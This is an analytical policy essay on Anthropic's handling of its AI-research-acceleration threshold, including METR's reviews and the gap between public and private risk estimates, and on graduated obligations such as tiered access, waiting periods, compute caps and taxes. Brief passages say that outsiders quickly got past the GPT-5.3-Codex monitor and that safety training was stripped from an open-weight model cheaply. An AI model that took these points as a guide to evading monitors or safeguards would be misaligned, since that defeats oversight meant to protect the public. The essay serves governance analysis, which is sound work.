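The old policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model reached the higher threshold if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

The evidence that models were below these thresholds was already thin. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a summary of an earlier system card in which Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were all close to saturation, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Heavy users of the model estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3.

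Those figures don't mean that overall progress had doubled. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a faster researcher still has to wait for them to run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing are about equally important for finding better methods, and growth in training computing adds separately to progress. On those assumptions, doubling every researcher's productivity would speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%. (Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself.)

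For Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If one in ten employees thought a model had crossed a threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

Anthropic used the survey again in its first Risk Report, which was published alongside version 3.0 and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as negative, which made the model look less capable.

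METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate any key field, and because there were no public reports that the model had done so. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably correct, even though its own evidence was weak. That fits Karnofsky's view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, but it doesn't show how the company would have judged a model that came closer to having this ability.

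### Just under two in August

Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April, Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's speed-up fell well short of doubling the pace of progress, according to Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity.

Anthropic changed the definition again in July. A model now meets the threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The two definitions use different baselines, so the same rate of progress could count as a doubling under only one of them.

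In the public version of the August Risk Report, which described the position on 15 July, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly boosted its research but had not doubled it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

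METR, which had read the private version, thought the public version understated the acceleration. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied the factor of 1.97 mentioned earlier, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

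The public wording was defensible as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, which most of the relevant researchers shared. But Anthropic had been more cautious with Claude Opus 4, activating biology safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. By that standard, the August figures would have been enough for Anthropic to treat the research threshold as crossed.

The definition also counts expected progress. A company with an estimate of 1.97 and steadily improving models had some reason to expect to pass 2 soon.

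### Met in November

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied internal records and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not test the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

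Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

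Staff told METR in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls show how much self-reported personal productivity can differ from the quantity in the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said the same in an amended filing for its stock market listing. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

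| | February 2026, old policy | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Automate an entry-level researcher's job; above that, dramatically speed up AI progress | Progress at double the earlier rate, observed or expected | Same as in August |
| Consequence of crossing | A written safety case; at the higher level, security that might require a long pause | Security projects, fuller records, outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports | Same as in August |
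| Main evidence | Survey of 16 staff | Internal indicators, with a central estimate just below two | Rate of progress and expected models |
| Anthropic's judgement | Not crossed | Not yet crossed | Crossed |

### Other explanations for the November decision

Anthropic declared the threshold crossed within nine months of greatly reducing the burden that crossing it would place on the company, as we would expect if Karnofsky's account is right. But its models also improved a great deal in those months, so a company that reported its risk with perfect honesty throughout could have made the same judgements at the same times.

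The two changes of definition make the comparison even harder. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have concluded about its November models under the old thresholds, when crossing one could have led to a pause. Outside reviewers could apply the old definitions to those models now, but this would show only whether the models met the definitions, not whether Anthropic would have admitted it.

Outside scrutiny may have mattered more than the lighter consequences of crossing the threshold. METR had just published an estimate of about two, so a denial would have been awkward. Anthropic also made the declaration in a document for investors, and companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in such filings.

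Anthropic may even have had reasons to declare the threshold crossed. Its chief executive had been calling for a slowdown since September because of AI's growing role in AI research, and the declaration supported that argument. Some investors may also have liked the news that progress was accelerating.

The August evidence is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with Karnofsky's argument. Crossing the threshold already had much milder consequences by then, yet Anthropic judged itself to be just on the favourable side and sounded more certain in public than in private. The best-documented understatement in this case therefore came after the reform. This may be partly because METR could compare the August public report with a private version and extensive internal data, while nobody has published a similar comparison for the models Anthropic judged under the old policy.

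The August report also shows that crossing a threshold still brought extra work and public attention, and could trigger outside review. These consequences were small compared with a long pause, so they may have influenced the wording less than habit or honest rounding did.

A better test would compare companies that face different consequences at the same time. OpenAI still requires safeguards when a model reaches its thresholds for AI self-improvement. If METR examined OpenAI's records as closely as it examined Anthropic's, it could check whether OpenAI's estimates fall further below METR's than Anthropic's do. The companies differ in many other ways, so even if the gap were clear, researchers would need to find the same pattern at several more developers before attributing it to the gate.

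## Proposals for graduated AI obligations

AI developers have tried two kinds of graduated restriction, mostly by choice. They have given some people access to a model before others, and they have delayed training, releasing or using a model for limited periods. Four other ideas have been proposed but not tried: capital reserves for AI, taxes that rise with a model's danger, caps on research computing, and safeguards that tighten by formula.

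### Varying who can use the model

Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely but ran a programme called Trusted Access alongside it. Anthropic had outlined a similar system in October 2024, when it planned to adjust safeguards for some partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use of the model would be.

Limited release can also give defenders a head start. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). The paper models cybersecurity as a race. A software company has to detect a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to detect the flaw, build an exploit and use it, or work backwards from the patch. If both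 sides get a new AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has the shorter route. Defenders benefit more if they get the model first, and the developer weighs that benefit against the revenue it loses by waiting.

The speeds in this model came from a panel of language models, not from measured attacks, so the model supports the general idea of a head start better than any particular length. It also includes only one AI developer, although a rival's release can end a head start early. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

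Anterola and colleagues turn access into a number. Their harm estimate, described earlier, includes a multiplier for how the developer releases the model:

$$E[H_r] = s_r \times E[H]$$

E[H] is the expected yearly harm under public access, and *s_r* is the multiplier for release condition *r*. The multiplier is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for published weights because users can remove the safeguards. For Mythos Preview, with estimated harm of about $68 billion a year under public access, a multiplier of 5% gives $3.4 billion and 1% gives $680 million.

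Staying below $1 billion requires a multiplier of about 1.5% or less, which leaves little room for mistakes. If vetting wrongly admits one would-be attacker in 50, that alone makes the multiplier about 2%, without counting stolen accounts or tricks that get past the monitoring. Anterola and colleagues chose their multipliers by judgement and consider the result for trusted access uncertain. They are more confident that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds even at the bottom of their range for worldwide cybercrime. Their estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help offset three quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion, and a multiplier of 3% would be low enough to stay below $1 billion.

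The proposed thresholds above the cyber-range threshold cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. No regulator can enforce any of these thresholds yet, and California's law holds developers only to their own frameworks.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download the weakest systems. Many users of the middle tier would have to register and identify themselves. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest systems, and their use would be recorded. Each system would be assigned a tier for its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest of these tiers would apply. This would make it harder to understate a system's risk, because a developer gains nothing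 by lowering one score if another still puts the system in the higher tier.

### Varying time and scrutiny

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of proposing what a summary titled *responsible scaling policy v3* calls a "regulatory ladder" that scales with increasing risk. On 8 July, Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting its goal of producing a roadmap for policymakers.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes obligations with few gradations. They would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. All of these companies would have to test their models, publish risk reports, engage an independent evaluator and maintain strong security, and the government could block or deter dangerous deployments. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue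 and with repeated violations, rather than with how dangerous a model is. Anthropic also suggests that governments could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models improve, which would graduate the rules over time rather than between models.

Anthropic has since promised a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. By 15 January 2027 it plans to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

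Anthropic has also delayed its own work. In November, Amodei announced that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The delay runs from November to January and applies to pretraining, the first major stage of training, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It is separate from Anthropic's pause in releases, which the company intends to maintain until its classifiers against misuse improve. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on a third delay, in which Anthropic limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

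Amodei proposes that US law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still be useful despite its small effect on capabilities, because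 Anthropic's stated purpose was to gain time for security and alignment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their estimates are not independent of Lifland's. In both sets of estimates, a longer wait produces a longer delay, which a graduated obligation needs. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that 14 days is far too short, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. This objection supports a longer wait or a full stop, but not a gate that depends on the developer's own estimate.

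The waiting period still contains a notch, because it starts only when a model is "significantly" more capable. A developer could argue that its new model is a minor upgrade, or split a large upgrade into several small ones. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement.

Amodei also proposes a gate that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on research computing too, but prefers the gate because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Karnofsky saw this benefit under Anthropic's old policy, but also saw pressure on risk assessments. Amodei's version would add outside testing and embedded evaluators, which should make it harder for a company to give in to that pressure.

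### Varying what the developer pays

An informal 2026 proposal comes closest to copying bank capital requirements. It would require a developer to hold a reserve equal to a share of its token revenue, the money customers pay for the text its models process. The illustrative rates are 1% to 3% for specialised systems with mostly provable outputs, 5% to 10% for general models that pass outside tests, and 20% to 35% or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify.

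These rates create large notches. A developer with $20 billion of token revenue frees $2 billion by moving from a 20% rate to a 10% rate. At the 7-point gap used earlier between the cost of equity and that of other funding, this saves $140 million a year.

Token revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A popular homework assistant brings in a lot of revenue, while a dangerous model used only for a company's internal research brings in none. Even a 35% reserve would be $7 billion in this example, which would cover less than 1% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. The reserve could still give shareholders a reason to prefer safer models, but only if someone other than the developer decides which rate applies.

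Taxes are further along politically. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Faivre and Cen see three uses for AI taxes: discouraging harmful activity, sharing AI's gains and costs more fairly, and paying for oversight. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit payments, and Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority.

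A tax on the electricity used for AI could rely on existing utility meters, although separating AI from other computing is harder. But a data centre would pay the same tax per unit whether it was running weather forecasts or training a model that can hack into banks. A developer that trained the hacking model more efficiently would pay less tax without making the model any safer. The developer could also move its computing somewhere with a lower tax.

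A tax equal to the expected harm would avoid the first two problems, but someone would have to estimate the harm. For a public release of Mythos Preview, the method of Anterola and colleagues gives a tax of $14 billion to $136 billion a year, depending only on which estimate of worldwide cybercrime the government uses.

### Varying the controls

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes controls that tighten automatically as AI capabilities grow. It uses three buffer metrics: Effective Compute-at-Risk, Cumulative Red-Team Hours and an Alignment Robustness Score. Faster growth would trigger stronger safeguards, much as a riskier loan book raises a bank's capital requirement. The rules would also cover systems that companies use only internally, which a release gate does not cover. The paper outlines exercises that could test the design.

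Hours of red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) are easy to count, but they measure effort rather than safety. OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex at length, and outsiders still quickly found a new way past it. An alignment score would be closer to what matters, but like capability scores, it would depend on choices about testing. If a formula used that score to set the safeguards, developers would gain financially from each extra point.

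Another proposal would control how developers use their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then shift computing away from capability research and towards customers and safety. In their example, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI.

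A regulator could raise or lower such a cap one percentage point at a time. Because the cap doesn't depend on a developer's estimate of danger, it gives the developer no reason to understate that danger. But it does give the developer a reason to relabel capability research as safety research, and the two often overlap.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a milder change that moves computing from customers to safety research. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

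### Four steps in place of one gate

Suppose a regulator replaces the earlier gate, which costs the developer *C*, with four lines 20 points apart. Each line a model crosses requires another set of safeguards costing *C*/4, so a model above all four still costs the developer *C*.

A developer that knows its score is half a point over the single gate can save all of *C* by understating the score by one point. With four steps, a one-point understatement saves at most *C*/4. If *C* is $50 million, that is $12.5 million instead of $50 million. A developer just over the top line would have to understate its score by more than 60 points to save the full $50 million, and an understatement that large would be hard to explain.

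Smaller jumps help most when cheating has a fixed cost. If shading a self-assessment brings an expected penalty of $20 million, shading pays at the single gate but not at any one of the four steps. To profit under the four steps, the developer would need to cross two thresholds at once, which requires shading the score by more than 20 points.

The drawback is that developers and regulators have four thresholds to dispute instead of one. On a 100-point scale, the share of scores within 5 points of a threshold rises from 10% to 40%. Each threshold needs its own definition, tests and list of safeguards, and developers can lobby over all of them. The steps spread the incentive to understate risk over more scores without reducing the total incentive, as narrower surcharge bands do for banks.

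The steps also need a precise test. The next table compares different spacings between the lines. The second column is for a developer that fixes its methods before testing. Under the single gate, one point is worth up to 8% of *C* to this developer. The last two columns give the chance that a model in the middle of a band scores in that band.

| Distance between lines | Most that one point saves on average, *d* = 5 | Right band, *d* = 5 | Right band, *d* = 15 |
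| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 2.0% of *C* | 95% | 50% |
| 10 points | 2.5% of *C* | 68% | 26% |
| 5 points | 4.8% of *C* | 38% | 13% |

When the lines are only 5 points apart, all four fall within the test's noise and act like one slightly blurred gate. The lines need to be about four times *d* apart for a 95% chance of putting a model in the right band, and even then a model close to a line can easily be put in the wrong one.

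Ten attempts on the cyber range give a *d* of roughly 15 points. If the thresholds were completion rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the 95% interval would overlap three of the five bands for GPT-5.5, which completed 2 of 10 attempts, and four for Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10. Luck would largely decide which safeguards each model needed, and four thresholds would be no better than one. Bands 20 points wide become usable with enough attempts to bring *d* down to 5.

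### Five questions for each proposal

The worked example assumes that safeguards can be added a quarter at a time and that each quarter does some good, which isn't always true. The table assesses the main proposals on this and on four other features that help a graduated charge work for banks.

| Proposal | Is there a measurable unit? | Do errors average out? | Does a partial safeguard give partial protection? | Does harm rise smoothly? | Can outcomes correct the estimate? |
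| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiered access for cyber | Partly: the share of attackers admitted | Yes, across many users | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, from attacks and audits |
| Waiting periods | Yes: days | No, a few models a year | Yes, if companies use the time well | Unclear | Partly |
| Caps on research computing | Yes, with an audit | Partly, across many projects | Probably | Unclear | Partly |
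| Capital reserve | Revenue yes, danger no | No | Only by changing incentives | Depends on the danger | Rarely for disasters |
| Electricity tax | Yes | Yes, across many meter readings | For energy costs, but hardly for misuse | Mostly, for energy costs | Yes, for energy costs |
| Buffer metrics | Hours yes, alignment uncertain | No | Depends on the safeguard | Possibly abrupt | Only for smaller failures |

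Tiered access for cyber comes closest to bank lending because a developer may vet thousands of applicants, and an auditor can measure how well it does so. If the auditor submits 500 fake applications that should fail and 10 succeed, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a plausible range of 1% to 4%. Cyberattacks are also common enough to show whether an estimate was badly wrong. Anterola and colleagues attribute about 73% of their estimated harm to common attacks such as phishing, each of which does limited damage, so total harm probably rises fairly smoothly with access.

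Even for cyber, a half-effective safeguard can give much less than half the protection of a fully effective one. If a classifier blocks 50% of dangerous requests, someone who tries five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. If it blocks 99%, someone who tries 100 times still has about a 63% chance. Suspending accounts after a few blocked requests makes both classifiers far more useful, but only if attackers can't easily open new accounts. A developer that adds vetting, classifiers and monitoring one step at a time may therefore get little protection until all three are in place.

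Biology does worse on most of the questions. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, all of which must succeed. If AI doubles an attacker's chance at one stage, the overall chance of success doubles, and if it does so at all six, the overall chance rises 64-fold. Harm could therefore rise slowly while AI helps only with planning, then very steeply once it also helps with practical work. They concluded that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical limit for biology. A regulator that introduced four tiers now would have no scale on which to define them.

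Waiting periods have the clearest unit, and their length need not depend on a risk estimate. It is harder to tell how much each extra week improves safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, a few months would help only a little. The delay also helps only if the company uses it for testing, security and alignment.

### A hard limit for what nobody can undo

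A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies others have downloaded. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with published weights, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how safe modified versions are.

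A developer that holds back a model this year can still publish it next year, but once it publishes the model it can't recall the copies, and tightening a graduated rule later wouldn't help. This is a good reason to forbid publishing models above some level of capability, with a wide safety margin, even if graduated rules govern other kinds of access. Regulators can easily see whether a company has published a model, though they would still have to judge whether it is dangerous enough for the ban to apply.

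A ban on open weights would also have drawbacks. People use open models to keep their data private, serve neglected languages and do independent research, and these models reduce dependence on a few companies. Toh and Jain would therefore keep weights open for less capable systems.

The theft of model weights is just as hard to undo. If security stops amateurs but not state-backed hackers, the hackers can still take the weights, and they need to succeed only once. Obligations that increase in small steps are therefore also poorly suited to securing the most dangerous weights.

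### Payment as permission

A charge can look like the price of permission to deploy. If a developer expects to earn $10 billion from a release that carries a $1 billion charge, it will pay, and may then tell critics that it has already covered the risk. That would be reasonable if the charge reflected the true expected harm and the money could repair the damage, but not if the developer had supplied a low estimate or the harm was irreversible.

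Gates can create the same false comfort. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and there would be strong pressure to keep going. Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models, which would let companies carry on as before. A developer that passes a gate also pays nothing for the risk that remains. As a stopgap, Westover would limit AI research directly, for instance by making companies wait six months before using a new model in that research.

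One protection is to keep a developer's other duties in force after it has paid a charge or passed a deployment gate. Amodei argues that complying with AI regulation should not shield a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough. A government could similarly specify that paying a charge neither protects a developer from lawsuits nor lets it cross a hard limit, much like the systems in economic theory that combine charges with limits.

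Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to help fund oversight, because many proposals need expertise that governments struggle to afford. But a regulator funded by charges on individual releases would lose income every time it blocked one. A fixed yearly levy on large developers could pay for the same expertise without giving the regulator a financial stake in each approval.
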